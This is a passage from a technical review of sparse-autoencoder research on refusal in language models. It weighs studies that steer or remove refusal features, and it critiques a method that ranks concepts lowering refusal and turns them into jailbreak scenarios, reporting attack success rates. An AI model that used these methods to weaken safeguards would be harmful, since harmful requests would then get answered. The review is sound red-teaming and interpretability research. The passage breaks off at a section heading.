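Ablation showed less overlap between kinds of refusal. In Gemma, removing the direction for any one kind stopped at most 14% of refusals on a test set drawn from all 11 kinds. Removing a direction built from all 11 stopped 46% in Gemma, 38% in Llama and 35% in Qwen, averaged over five samples of prompts. (The paper's main table gives 70% to 87% for this mixed direction, but the appendix lists those numbers under other ways of choosing the prompts.) Adding any one of several directions is therefore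 enough to raise refusal, but removing just one usually leaves most refusals in place.

Joad and colleagues attribute the similar effects to a shared core of features. For each of 11 kinds of refusal, they listed the 1,000 features with the highest separation, out of a dictionary of 16,384. Depending on the layer, between 878 and 893 features appeared on all 11 lists. This overlap means little unless at least 1,000 features fire more often on refused prompts. Otherwise, the remaining places on each list go to features with zero separation, and a fixed rule for breaking ties could put the same ones on every list. Ten of the 11 comparisons also used the same pool of harmless prompts, which by itself makes the lists more alike.

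The meanings of the shared features are unstable too. One was labeled "Malware and doxxing requests" on prompts about crime, but on prompts about unsupported tasks its label was about translating and transcribing attached media. Perhaps it detects requests for something the model won't provide. A label based on only one set of prompts would have been misleading.

### Following the gradient of refusal

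A feature can fire on refused prompts without influencing refusal. Gradients come closer to measuring influence. By the first-order formula, a small push along v changes refusal by about v · g, and a decoder direction can stand in for v. A single backward pass through the model therefore scores every feature in the dictionary:

score of feature i = Σ (dᵢ · g at token t), summed over the prompt's tokens

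In an exploratory study, researchers used this method to find early features that influence refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They measured refusal as the activation's component along the refusal direction at layer 15 and took the gradient of this measure at layer 5. They wrote three prompts that the model answered but came close to refusing. The prompts asked about hugging someone, testing a new bacterium in a lab, and getting a client to pay.

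The top features suggested a harmful reading of each prompt, such as sexual content, infectious disease or a scam. Adding one of them to the prompt's tokens made the model refuse, usually for a reason that matched the feature. With the infectious-disease feature, the model warned of a dangerous pathogen. The features with the most negative scores for the hugging prompt concerned greetings and farewells. They seem to represent a harmless reading of the request, and a scenario might lower refusal in roughly this way. But the steering tests covered only features that raise refusal. The researchers also called the prompts very cherry-picked and expected the method to work less well further from the border, where most plainly harmful requests lie.

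Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, combined the gradient with the refusal direction. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, they took the ten features per layer whose decoder directions were most similar to the refusal direction, then ranked these by *attribution patching*. This estimates how the first word of the reply would change if a feature's activation took its value from a run with the refusal direction removed:

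estimated effect ≈ gradient × (activation without the refusal direction − original activation)

They averaged the gradient over ten points between the two activations, because the gradient at one point can poorly predict the effect of a large change. They kept the top 20 features, multiplied their activations by a negative number, and checked whether the model gave harmful answers. It often did, and it did so more often than when they chose features by attribution patching alone.

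Attribution patching alone often picked features in Gemma related to creativity or programming syntax. Yeo and colleagues treated these as noise because they have no obvious connection to harm or refusal. But fiction and code are two of the main kinds of scenario, so such features might be worth keeping in a search for scenario concepts. Intervening on the set chosen by attribution patching alone rarely produced harmful answers in Gemma, which counts against these features. However, the researchers scaled activations on plain requests, where a fiction feature is likely to be near zero, so scaling would barely change it.

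In the next experiment, Yeo and colleagues separated harm features from refusal features. They found the top features for seven categories of harmful request, then called those common to all seven refusal features (7 in Gemma, 10 in Llama) and the rest harm features. Reversing the harm features weakened the refusal features by about half in both models, while reversing random sets of features 100 times as large weakened them by 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama. Harm features therefore seem to act upstream of refusal features, at least on plainly worded requests. But the labels depend on which features recur across categories, and all the features had already passed a test for similarity to the refusal direction, which would have excluded any harm feature unlike that direction.

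To study how jailbreaks affect the features, Yeo and colleagues took requests rewritten to sound harmless, had another model restore the explicit wording, and kept the pairs in which the model refused the explicit version. The table shows how much weaker the features were in the harmless-sounding version.

| | Gemma: refusal features | Gemma: harm features | Llama: refusal features | Llama: harm features |
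|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model answered the rewritten request | 73% | 49% | 40% | 10% |
| Model refused both versions | 18% | 30% | 10% | 5% |

In Gemma, both sets of features weakened, which looks like a mixture of hidden harm and blocked refusal. In Llama, mainly the refusal features weakened. Chua and colleagues found nearly the opposite for rewritten requests in the same model, with a low harmfulness reading and a high refusal reading. The two studies used different rewritten prompts and layers and defined harm differently, so either result could be specific to its method.

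Yeo and colleagues also ran a test close to scenario framing, in which they left the request unchanged and added a suffix that framed it as fiction or satire. The suffix weakened the refusal features by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama. In one Gemma example, most of the drop came at the word that marked the text as fiction, and reversing the harm features after that word had much less additional effect. Fictional framing may therefore affect refusal partly through the same route as harm features, but one example is not enough to establish this.

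They also trained linear probes to tell plainly worded harmful requests from harmless ones, then tested them on rewritten harmful requests that the models had answered. A probe that tracked refusal should have classified these as harmless. In Llama, a probe on the full activations did so for only 3% of them, compared with 66% for a probe on the refusal features alone. The full-activation probe had apparently learned to detect harm rather than refusal. Other refusal probes may have the same problem, including the one used by Peng and colleagues, although Peng and colleagues at least labelled their examples by refusal.

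### The cost of amplifying refusal features

If a few features control refusal, one might expect to make a model safer just by turning them up. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried this in Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft. They gave it one harmful request and collected the features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal, fewer than 100 in all. After trying candidates one by one on 250 test prompts, they settled on a single feature and clamped it, which means holding its activation at a fixed value c:

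h → h + (c − z)d

Here z is the feature's normal activation and d is its decoder direction. On a mathematics question, z is probably zero, so steering adds the full c × d at every token, even though the question has nothing to do with refusal.

| | Unsteered | Clamped at 10 | Clamped at 12 | Safety instruction in the system message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 69.5% |
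| Harmless prompts refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 18.1% |
| ASR of a multi-turn attack | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% | 29.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 83.5% |

Steering made the model safer, but at the higher setting the model also refused most harmless prompts and got fewer than half as many mathematics problems right. The lost accuracy came from wrong answers rather than refusals, since O'Brien and colleagues found no benchmark question that the steered model refused. On multiple-choice questions, it strongly favored option C.

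O'Brien and colleagues then amplified a feature that makes the model talk about philosophy. This also lowered the benchmark scores, sometimes more than the refusal feature did. The losses therefore seem to come from the general disturbance that a large vector causes, and probably not from safety as such, although the researchers didn't test the mechanism. Amplifying a refusal feature in Llama 3.1 8B led to similar losses.

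The effect of changing a feature depends on the method. Yeo and colleagues multiplied the feature's activation, which has no effect on prompts where the feature is inactive. CC-Delta adds a fixed shift even when the feature is inactive, so it also affects harmless prompts, but it spreads the change over many features. It mainly harmed instruction following, while general knowledge stayed mostly intact at moderate strengths.

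In *REINS*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that amplifying refusal isn't enough when a scenario has already led the model toward a harmful answer. They built a test set of 900 harmful requests framed with roles, professional pretexts and formatting demands, each with a matched safe request. Existing SAE methods didn't reliably produce refusals on these prompts. Some interventions were too weak, and others lowered the rate of harmful answers only because they made the model's output incoherent.

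REINS changes two sets of features. To find the first set, the researchers let the unsteered model begin its reply and compute

attribution = activation × gradient

for each feature, where the gradient measures support for the opening the model has just written. They set the features that most support a harmful opening to zero throughout the reply. The second set comes from 16 example refusals. A feature qualifies if it is more active in those refusals than in both ordinary answers and the model's own harmful answers, which filters out features of assistant-style writing in general. The researchers add these features only at the first few tokens of the reply. An optional gate switches the whole procedure on only for prompts that look risky, which should avoid most of the damage to unrelated tasks.

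Ding and colleagues report far fewer harmful answers and many more coherent refusals, with general abilities largely intact. The gate reduced the side effects further. But they tested base models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-2B, so it's unclear how much REINS would add to a model that has already had refusal training. They also revised the test prompts until the 4B model answered about 90% of them harmfully. This makes the prompts a hard test for defences, but the harmful-answer rate is weak evidence of how well scenarios work in general.

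### Scenario concepts or features of refusal

None of these methods was designed to find scenario concepts, and most would probably miss one. The concepts a researcher can find depend on which prompts they compare and which tokens they read.

| Study | Comparison | Tokens read | Likely kind of feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assogba and colleagues | Request alone and inside a scenario | Request | Parts of the request's representation that scenarios weaken |
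| Joad and colleagues | Refused and answered prompts | Last before the reply | Refusal, and the topics that lead to it |
| Yeo and colleagues | Refusal direction present and removed | Whole prompt | Harm and refusal |
| O'Brien and colleagues | None (one refusal, then tests of each candidate) | Reply | The writing of a refusal |
| Ding and colleagues | Refusals and other answers, plus support for a harmful opening | Reply | Refusal, and the content of the harmful answer |

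Only CC-Delta compares prompts that are identical except for the scenario, but it doesn't measure features on the scenario's own tokens. A fiction feature would probably be most active on the sentences that set up the story. It might also be active on the request's tokens, but CC-Delta would then be less likely to select it, because the method favors changes that many scenarios share.

Peng and colleagues propose that a scenario activates concepts that lower refusal, whereas the top features from CC-Delta all weakened. Both could be true if a fiction feature activates in the opening sentences and attention carries its effect to the request, where it weakens features that would normally lead to refusal. CC-Delta would then record only the weakening.

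A researcher could look for the first half by comparing features at the scenario's tokens with features in neutral text of the same length. Putting harmless requests in the same scenario would show whether a feature appears with the scenario itself or only when the request is harmful. This comparison would still yield many features unrelated to refusal, such as those for dialogue or table borders, so the researcher would also need to test how each candidate affects the model.

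## Searching a dictionary for concepts that lower refusal

Peng and colleagues find candidate features by adding every feature in the dictionary to the model, one at a time, and recording how the refusal score changes, rather than by comparing prompts. A language model then turns the features that lower refusal most into descriptions of scenarios, which is why they call the method Concept2Scenario.

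The SAEs have 65,536 features, with 64 active at each token. Half of their training data came from SlimPajama, a public collection of pretraining text, and half from BeaverTails. At layer 27 in Llama, the SAE accounts for about 76% of the variance in the activations, so the search can't find anything that lies only in the other 24%.

*Safety Dictionary Top-K*, from the Hugging Face account SKwra, lists two layers for each model's published SAEs, which are layers 27 and 31 for Llama. Layer 31 is the last layer, so steering the user's tokens there can't affect the template token where the probe measures refusal. The search in Llama must therefore have used layer 27, which leaves only four layers for an effect on refusal to develop. It could easily miss a concept that works in layers 10 to 15, where Chowdhury and colleagues traced much of roleplay's effect.

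### Scoring features and pairs

Let dᵢ be the decoder direction of feature i and sᵢ the strength chosen for it. The researchers add sᵢdᵢ to the activations at every token of the user's text, run the rest of the model and read the refusal score. The *attribution score* is the average change over N = 5,000 harmful requests from BeaverTails:

Δᵢ = (1/N) × Σ [rᵢ(x) − r(x)]

Here r(x) is the refusal score for request x without steering, and rᵢ(x) is the score with feature i added. A negative Δᵢ means feature i lowers refusal. Testing every feature on every request takes about 328 million runs through the last few layers.

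For two features, the researchers add both at once and subtract what each does alone:

Γᵢⱼ = (1/N) × Σ [rᵢⱼ(x) − r(x)] − Δᵢ − Δⱼ

This is the *interaction score*. It is zero if the pair's effect equals the sum of the two separate effects, and negative if the pair lowers refusal by more than that sum.

As an example, take three requests, a fiction feature and a table feature. All of the refusal scores here are invented:

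| Request | No steering | Fiction added | Table added | Both added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Mean | 8 | 7 | 7 | 5 |

Each feature alone lowers the mean from 8 to 7, so each has an attribution score of −1. Together they lower it by 3, so the interaction score is −3 − (−1) − (−1) = −1. The effects vary across requests, and the fiction feature had no effect on the second one.

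Measuring what a feature does is an improvement on counting how often it fires, as Joad and colleagues did. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, compared the two kinds of evidence in four model-SAE pairs. In one example, which they picked after seeing the results, Gemma 2 9B had to name the language people speak in Turkey. Removing the top feature in a statistical ranking barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

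They also used linear probes, fitted to ordinary prompts, to predict the effect of removing a feature. The probes got the sign of the change right in 17% to 35% of cases, compared with 91% to 97% for the gradient. The probes probably did worse than chance because they read only the last token, so they predict no change for a feature that fires elsewhere. Guo and colleagues prove that how the output varies with a feature across natural prompts doesn't, in general, determine how the output responds when someone changes the feature. The attribution score measures that response directly, but only for one particular intervention.

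### Setting the strength

The decoder directions all have length 1, so sᵢ sets how far the push moves the activations. Peng and colleagues set sᵢ to the 25th percentile of the feature's positive activations on pretraining text, counting only tokens where it is among the 64 active features.

They set the strength separately for each feature because natural activations differ so much between features. Within each model, the 25th percentiles vary by a factor of roughly 60 to 120. If one feature is typically active at 0.5 and another at 50, a strength of 5 would be ten times the usual level for the first and a tenth of it for the second. The two results would then be poor evidence of which concept matters more to refusal.

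This is a better choice than the fixed strength of 100 used in the experiment with scenario directions. That strength was probably too high, since Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, measured an average activation norm of only about 35 at layer 19 of the same model.

Setting the strength this way also affects the ranking. By the first-order formula, Δᵢ is roughly sᵢ × (dᵢ · g), where g is the gradient of the refusal score. A feature can therefore rank highly either because its direction points against refusal or because it usually fires strongly. With invented numbers, a feature with sᵢ = 0.5 and dᵢ · g = −0.4 scores −0.2, while one with sᵢ = 50 and dᵢ · g = −0.02 scores −1. The second feature ranks higher even though its direction has only a twentieth of the effect per unit of length. The ranking is suitable for studying what happens when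 a feature fires at its usual level, but it's misleading as a list of the features most closely tied to refusal.

The search also adds a feature at every token of the request, and few features would ever be active like that in real text. The average feature is active at one token in 1,024 (64 out of 65,536).

### How far single features lower refusal

Peng and colleagues report each change as a percentage of the mean refusal score without steering, r̄:

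normalised change = 100 × Δᵢ / r̄

The vast majority of features change the score by well under 1% in either direction. The strongest ones lower it by about 30% in Llama and Ministral, but by only about 2% in Qwen. The researchers keep the 0.1% of features that lower the score most, about 66 per model.

Even a 30% drop is modest. The requests in the scenario-direction experiment had a mean refusal score of 9.44. A 30% drop would lower that to 6.6, but the estimated chance of refusal would only fall from 99.99% to about 99.9%. The mean over the 5,000 BeaverTails requests may well be lower, because the models answer some of them. Training the probe required 1,400 answered examples from the same collection. If r̄ were 2, a 30% drop would be 0.6 points.

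The small effects in Qwen might mean that its refusal is robust to single concepts, as Peng and colleagues suggest. But their refusal probe might also miss part of what a feature does, since the case for the probe is weakest in Qwen, whose base model already refused nearly everything. Dividing by r̄ removes the difference in scale between the three probes but doesn't make them equally good measures of refusal.

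Some of these effects reverse at higher strengths. The researchers tested each model's top 50 features on 200 HarmBench requests, at strengths from −1 to 4 times the calibrated value. They counted a reversal only if the 95% confidence interval for the rise in refusal between two neighbouring strengths was entirely above zero. Like Kumar and Ahuja, they suspect that strong steering moves the activations outside the model's normal range.

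Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that a steering curve can reverse for different reasons. They steered Qwen3-1.7B along a feature that seemed to represent disclaimers about being an AI, using questions about the model's own nature. Without steering, 87.5% of the replies contained a disclaimer. Strong negative steering cut this to 3.1%, but strong positive steering also cut it, to zero. At a moderate positive strength, the rate was 34.4%, and replies had begun to discuss contemplation and introspection instead, often repetitively. A second feature produced a similar curve only because the output broke down, with 88.9% of the replies at the strongest setting consisting of word loops or nonsense. The researchers had to read the replies to tell these cases apart. Peng and colleagues present their refusal-score curves without the replies, so readers can't make the same check.

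### Why a long list always has a tail

Peng and colleagues infer from the thin tail that a small set of concepts governs refusal, but independent draws from a normal distribution would also have a thin tail. With 65,536 draws, we'd expect the lowest to be about 4.3 standard deviations below the mean and the 66th lowest, which marks the lowest 0.1%, to be about 3.1 below it.

If the normalised changes followed a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 0.4%, about 99% of features would change the score by less than 1%, and the lowest of the 65,536 changes would be about −1.7%. Qwen's strongest feature, at about −2%, is only slightly more extreme. The strongest features in Llama and Ministral, at −30%, are far outside what a normal distribution would produce.

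Unequal strengths can produce a much longer tail, though. In an example with invented numbers, no feature in the dictionary has any special connection to refusal, 65,000 features have a strength of 1, and the other 536 have a strength of 50. Chance overlap with the gradient gives the weak features changes with a standard deviation of 0.2%. For the strong features, the standard deviation is 50 times larger, or 10%. We'd expect the largest decrease to be about 0.9% among the weak features and about 31% among the strong ones. More than 99% of all features would change the score by less than 1%, while the largest decrease would be about 30%. Peng and colleagues describe the same pattern in Llama and Ministral.

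I chose 536 to make the numbers come out.

The example shows that we can't rule out, from the shape of the distribution, that Llama's tail is an accident. It doesn't show that the tail is one, because real strengths surely vary more smoothly. Dividing each Δᵢ by sᵢ would show how much of the tail comes from features with large sᵢ.

The subject matter of the tail is some evidence that the tail didn't arise by chance. For the top 100 scenarios in each model, Peng and colleagues looked up which part of SlimPajama the source feature's most active texts came from. In Ministral, the most common source was GitHub, a site for sharing code, in 96 of the 100 cases. A random sample of the dictionary would be very unlikely to contain so many code features. But if Ministral's code features tend to shift refusal strongly in either direction, they would fill both ends of the ranking. This is easy to check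 by looking at the features that raise refusal most. If those are mostly about code too, this tendency is the better explanation.

### Choosing a null distribution

SAE directions are also closer to one another than independent random directions would be. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, examined 100 refusal-related features in a 65,536-feature SAE for Gemma 2 2B. On average, a feature's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.547 with its nearest neighbour. For random directions in that model's 2,304 dimensions, the figure would be about 0.09.

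Adding one feature therefore adds part of its neighbours. Khan and colleagues found that features in crowded regions needed a weaker push to raise the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. The rank correlation between crowding and the required strength reached −0.55 in Gemma 2 9B but was only around −0.2 in Llama. They tested only pushes that raise refusal, but crowding could have the same effect on pushes that lower it. A feature could then have a negative attribution score because of its neighbours, and several of the top 50 could be near copies of each other.

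Another difference is that an SAE learns directions in which real activations vary, and models tend to be more sensitive to those. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) compared SAE features with two kinds of random direction in GPT-2 small. The features always changed the model's predictions more than uniformly random directions did. Whether they also changed predictions more than random directions with the same covariance as real activations depended on the type of SAE and how sparse it was. A comparison with uniformly random directions would therefore make the features of almost any dictionary seem unusually influential.

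The ideal comparison would use meaningless directions that match the features in length, crowding and covariance. No simple method matches all three, but two come close in different ways. One is to rotate the whole dictionary at random, which would keep the length of every push and every cosine between features but break the connection between the dictionary and the model's activations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for testing interpretability results against explicit null models, and includes random rotations among them.

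The other method, from Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026), averages 30 differences between randomly paired activations. This gives a direction with realistic covariance but no consistent meaning, which they consider their strictest baseline. A handful of such directions isn't enough, because in their results the model's sensitivity differed by a factor of up to about 70 between directions.

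Either method can be used to pair each feature with a meaningless direction. Adding each direction at its feature's own strength sᵢ would give a second list of 65,536 scores. If that list also reached −30%, the tail in Llama would not be evidence about concepts. The strongest feature should be compared with the strongest direction in each of many such lists, because the strongest of 65,536 features would exceed a typical meaningless direction by chance alone. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen made this kind of comparison for differences in feature activation. They shuffled their samples 200 times and recorded the largest difference across all features each time.

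Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, warns that measuring causal effects doesn't remove the problem of testing thousands of features at once. Enkhbayar compared 512 features of a small model with synthetic counterparts that had the same correlations but no link to a text's sentiment. Only 129 features stood out enough from their counterparts to pass, with a target false discovery rate of 10%.

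A feature can correlate with sentiment by chance in a particular sample, but the refusal search averages over 5,000 requests, which makes a chance result unlikely. Adding one of the top features therefore probably lowers the refusal score on similar requests. It's much less certain that this happens because of the concept the feature represents.

### Whether the same concepts recur

A real set of refusal-lowering concepts should reappear when someone trains the SAE differently. Peng and colleagues changed one training setting at a time and compared each new list of top 50 concepts with the original. With a different random seed, 37 of the 50 matched. Replacing SlimPajama with another text collection gave 38 matches, and halving the dictionary to 32,768 features gave 32.

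This is good evidence that the search doesn't just pick up quirks of one dictionary, but the researchers report no estimate of how many matches unrelated lists would produce. Two random samples of 50 from the same 65,536 features would share 0.04 features on average. But the researchers matched concepts by hand, counting two as the same if their descriptions referred to the same specific scenario, so the number of chance matches could be large. If there were only 100 distinguishable descriptions, for instance, two random lists of 50 different ones would share 25 on average.

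Matching features by the cosine between their decoder directions would be less subjective. Having someone match the lists without knowing which came from the top of the ranking and which from the middle would also help. Even perfect agreement between dictionaries would not solve the loudness problem, because a feature that is loud in one dictionary is likely to be loud in the next.

### Pairs of concepts

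A dictionary of this size contains about 2.1 billion pairs, far too many to test. The published screen for Llama covers only the 300 pairs among the top 25 concepts. This makes the search practical, but it excludes pairs in which neither feature has much effect alone, such as when a model answers only if two changes occur together.

Peng and colleagues examined two of these pairs more closely, one joining two code concepts and the other joining fictional dialogue with course material. They varied the two strengths in each pair independently from 0 to 4 times the calibrated value. The interaction score was negative over 96.5% of the tested range for the first pair and 99.2% for the second, so the effect doesn't depend on one particular choice of strengths.

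A negative score doesn't have to mean that two different concepts reinforce each other. For small pushes, the first-order effects cancel and leave approximately

Γᵢⱼ ≈ sᵢsⱼ × (dᵢᵀHdⱼ)

where H contains the second derivatives of the refusal score, averaged over requests. Now suppose that the table feature in the invented example were nearly a copy of the fiction feature. Adding both would be like adding the fiction feature at twice the strength. The interaction score of −1 would then only mean that doubling the strength tripled the effect, from −1 to −3. Given how crowded these dictionaries are, the cosine between the two decoder directions should accompany every interaction score.

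Features at right angles can also produce a negative score for reasons unrelated to their meaning. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that models barely respond to small pushes and then respond strongly once a push is large enough. Two pushes of length 1 at right angles combine to a length of 1.41. If the model starts to respond strongly at 1.2, the two pushes together have a large effect even though each has little effect alone. This may matter less here, because this resistance to small pushes is weaker when fewer layers separate the push from the measurement, and the refusal search has only a few layers between them.

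Still, some joint effects depend on which features are involved. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three individually dispensable features in Qwen3-1.7B together, and 7 of 72 replies had placeholder text where the content should have been. They tried five other sets of three features, matched for the size of the combined push, and found no such replies among 360. The equivalent control for refusal would be to compute interaction scores for random pairs of features with matching strengths and cosines.

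### From a feature to a scenario

Attribution scores are assigned to directions, which cannot be written into a prompt, so Peng and colleagues use a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to interpret each top feature. It receives the words that the feature's decoder direction promotes and the passages on which the feature is most active, and summarises what they have in common. It then proposes a scenario that should activate the feature, with a name, a description and an example prompt, or reports that no workable scenario exists.

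Gemini writes the scenarios and invents part of them. One of Llama's features is active on help text about selecting cells in a spreadsheet, and Gemini turned it into a data-processing scenario for harmful requests. The help text contains nothing about harm or refusal, so Gemini supplied the connection to harmful requests. The researchers also tell Gemini that the feature lowers refusal, and its training data probably described many jailbreaks. A scenario's success could therefore come mostly from what Gemini learned about jailbreaks rather than from the feature.

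To check the translation, the researchers run the example prompt through the target model and rank all features by their average activation. The scenario passes if its source feature is among the top 1,000. If it isn't, the researchers show Gemini which words activated the feature and have it try again. By default, Gemini gets up to three attempts in total.

The top-1,000 check is lenient for short prompts, even though 1,000 features are only 1.5% of the dictionary. Only 64 features are active at each token, so a prompt of 15 tokens can activate at most 960, and all of them would pass. The check is stricter for longer prompts, though a feature could still pass by firing on a small part of the text. It catches scenarios unrelated to their source feature, but doesn't show that the feature is prominent.

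The example prompt contains a placeholder where the harmful request would be. The check therefore can't show whether the feature is active when a real request replaces the placeholder, or whether it is active on the request's own tokens, where the search added it. The researchers then discard the example and keep only the scenario's name and description. A new prompt written from that description may not activate the feature.

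More importantly, the check doesn't measure refusal. The search shows that adding the feature to plain requests lowers the refusal score, and the check shows that an example of the scenario activates the feature to some extent. These results don't establish that the scenario lowers the refusal score, because they involve different prompts, tokens and strengths. Even if it does, the feature may not be the cause, since a scenario activates hundreds of other features.

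Both gaps would be fairly cheap to close. One would put real requests into the scenario and measure the refusal score, then remove the feature's contribution from the activations and measure it again:

share through the feature = [r(scenario, feature removed) − r(scenario)] / [r(request alone) − r(scenario)]

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a request scores 9 alone and 4 inside the scenario, and that removing the feature raises the score to 4.5. The scenario then lowers the score by 5 points, and removing the feature restores 0.5 points, or 10% of the drop. The feature is active in the scenario, but most of the drop has some other cause.

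## Behavioural tests of the scenarios found

Peng and colleagues also tested whether attribution scores predict how a model answers. They used their scenarios in six existing attack methods and measured ASR on the three open models, with harmful requests from GuidedBench and HarmBench.

Each model has its own library of scenarios. For every request, an attacker model (a second language model that runs the attack) reads the library and picks the scenarios that seem to suit the request best. It picks one, three or five, depending on the attack. The attack success rate therefore depends on the attack, the attacker model's choices and the judge, as well as the scenarios.

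### Three parts of the ranking

The most direct test compares scenarios from three groups of concepts: those that lower refusal most, those that have almost no effect on it, and those that raise it most. Peng and colleagues report one mean ASR for each group, over all models, benchmarks and attacks. The table adds two averages calculated from the paper's main results.

| Scenarios given to the attack | Mean ASR |
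|---|---|
| None | 64.7% |
| From concepts that raise refusal most | 68.0% |
| From concepts with almost no effect | 69.4% |
| Written by a language model without attribution | 69.5% |
| From concepts that lower refusal most | 72.6% |

The three groups of concepts rank by ASR in the order that the attribution scores predict. This would happen one time in six even if the scores were unrelated to ASR, so the order alone is weak evidence. The highest and lowest groups also differ by only 4.6 points, even though they come from opposite ends of the attribution ranking.

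Scenarios from refusal-raising concepts increased the attack success rate (ASR) by 3.3 points over using no scenarios. If scenarios worked mainly by activating their source concepts, these should have reduced it. Scenarios from neutral concepts increased ASR by 4.7 points, about 60% of the best group's gain. Much of the benefit seems to come from having any scenarios at all.

One plausible reason is Gemini's own knowledge of jailbreaks, which would help all three groups and could hide part of a real difference between them. The concepts may therefore contribute more than the 3.2-point gap between the best group and the neutral one suggests.

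Peng and colleagues give no standard error or confidence interval for any ASR. They averaged three runs but don't report how much the runs differed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two conditions question by question:

standard error = √(Var(d) / n)

Here d is the difference between the conditions on one request, and n is the number of requests. Each request should count once, with its results averaged over models, attacks and runs, because treating repeated answers to one request as independent makes the standard error too small. The Python library *evalci* (2026) resamples whole questions for the same reason.

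If there are 400 requests and d has a standard deviation of 15 points (an invented figure), the standard error is 0.75 points and a 95% interval extends about 1.5 points either way. The gap of 3.2 points would be clearly above zero, but the gap of 1.4 points between neutral and refusal-raising concepts wouldn't be.

That calculation covers only the choice of requests. Each group has one library per model, and the results might have been a few points better or worse with other scenarios from the same part of the ranking.

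### The gain of 18.2 points

The scenarios improve average ASR by up to 18.2 percentage points, for Llama on GuidedBench, and the mean of the six gains is 7.9 points. The 18.2-point gain is measured against attacks with no added scenarios, so it includes any improvement that other scenarios would also have produced.

Peng and colleagues ran a control that helps separate the two. Gemini wrote 50 varied scenarios without any information from the target model, and the attacks used them in the same way. The researchers repeated this with three sets of scenarios and averaged the results.

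| Model and benchmark | Mean ASR, no added scenarios | Gain, control | Gain, attribution | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GuidedBench | 26.6% | −0.6 | +4.4 | 5.0 |
| Llama, GuidedBench | 74.0% | +12.9 | +18.2 | 5.3 |
| Ministral, GuidedBench | 90.2% | +4.8 | +5.7 | 0.9 |
| Qwen, HarmBench | 24.7% | −0.9 | +2.8 | 3.7 |
| Llama, HarmBench | 78.8% | +10.3 | +14.5 | 4.2 |
| Ministral, HarmBench | 94.0% | +2.0 | +2.0 | 0.0 |

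In the headline setting, the control gained 12.9 points, or 71% of the total gain, which leaves 5.3 points for attribution. The difference averages 3.2 points over all six settings. The gap between the best concepts and the neutral ones is also 3.2 points, so two different controls give the same estimate. Attribution probably adds about 3 points on these models and benchmarks.

The advantage is fairly consistent. Across six settings with six attacks each, the scenarios from attribution beat the control in 28 of the 36 combinations, tied in one and lost in seven. But the combinations aren't independent tests, because they share libraries and requests.

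The average advantage is about 4.4 points for Qwen, 4.8 for Llama and 0.5 for Ministral. If we treat the three as a sample of models, the 95% interval for the mean runs from −2.7 to 9.1. An interval from three models is bound to be wide. It doesn't cast doubt on the results for Qwen and Llama, but it means we can't say much about the advantage in other models.

Nearly half of the headline gain (8.5 of 18.2 points) comes from one attack, DeepInception on Llama. Its ASR rose from 33.3% to 84.5%, but the control raised it to 81.2%. Adding scenarios also means that a language model tailors the text to each request, whereas the original attack uses a fixed template. This tailoring could explain most of the increase, regardless of which scenarios are used.

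The size of the attribution scores doesn't seem to matter much across models either. Llama's strongest concepts have a much larger effect on the refusal score than Qwen's (30% against 2%), yet attribution's advantage over the control in the behavioural tests is nearly the same on both models. Ministral's results don't help answer this question because most attacks on it already succeed.

### Selecting scenarios by the answers they produce

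Someone who wants effective scenarios could try many candidates and keep the ones that work, without examining the model's internals. Peng and colleagues built such a search for Llama. A language model wrote 512 scenarios, and the search ranked them by their ASR on 5,000 requests and kept the best.

| Mean ASR on Llama | GuidedBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 86.9% | 89.1% |
| Behavioural search | 91.3% | 93.7% |
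| Attribution | 92.2% | 93.3% |

Attribution did about as well here as a method that selects scenarios directly for ASR, which makes this one of its better results. Both beat the control by 4 to 5 points. However, the comparison covers only Llama, and with ASR above 90%, neither method had much room to outperform the other.

The paper estimates that attribution also took far less compute than behavioural search, at 60.9 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100 chips compared with 1,060.6. Behavioural search used 137.9 GPU-hours to rewrite the requests and 922.7 to generate and judge the answers. Training the SAE, finding the strengths and scoring the concepts took 59.9 of the GPU-hours for attribution.

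The researchers estimated the remaining computing time by scaling down the time used for behavioural search in proportion to the number of calls. By this estimate, labelling 2,800 answers for the refusal probe took 1.01 GPU-hours, and generating and checking the scenarios, with up to 350 calls to Gemini, took 0.02. Gemini runs on Google's hardware, so the last figure is a guess, but even a large error would hardly change the total.

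The size of the behavioural search matters much more. Trying 512 scenarios on 5,000 requests takes 2.56 million prompts. If costs scale with the number of prompts, testing each scenario on 287 requests would cost the same as attribution:

1,060.6 × 287 / 5,000 ≈ 60.9 GPU-hours

With 287 requests, the standard error of each scenario's ASR is at most 3 points, compared with 0.7 for 5,000. That is probably precise enough to tell good scenarios from bad ones, and a search that dropped the worst candidates early would need even fewer prompts. Attribution takes much less compute than an exhaustive search, but it may not take less than a search that used fewer requests and dropped weak scenarios early.

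### Choosing the size of the library

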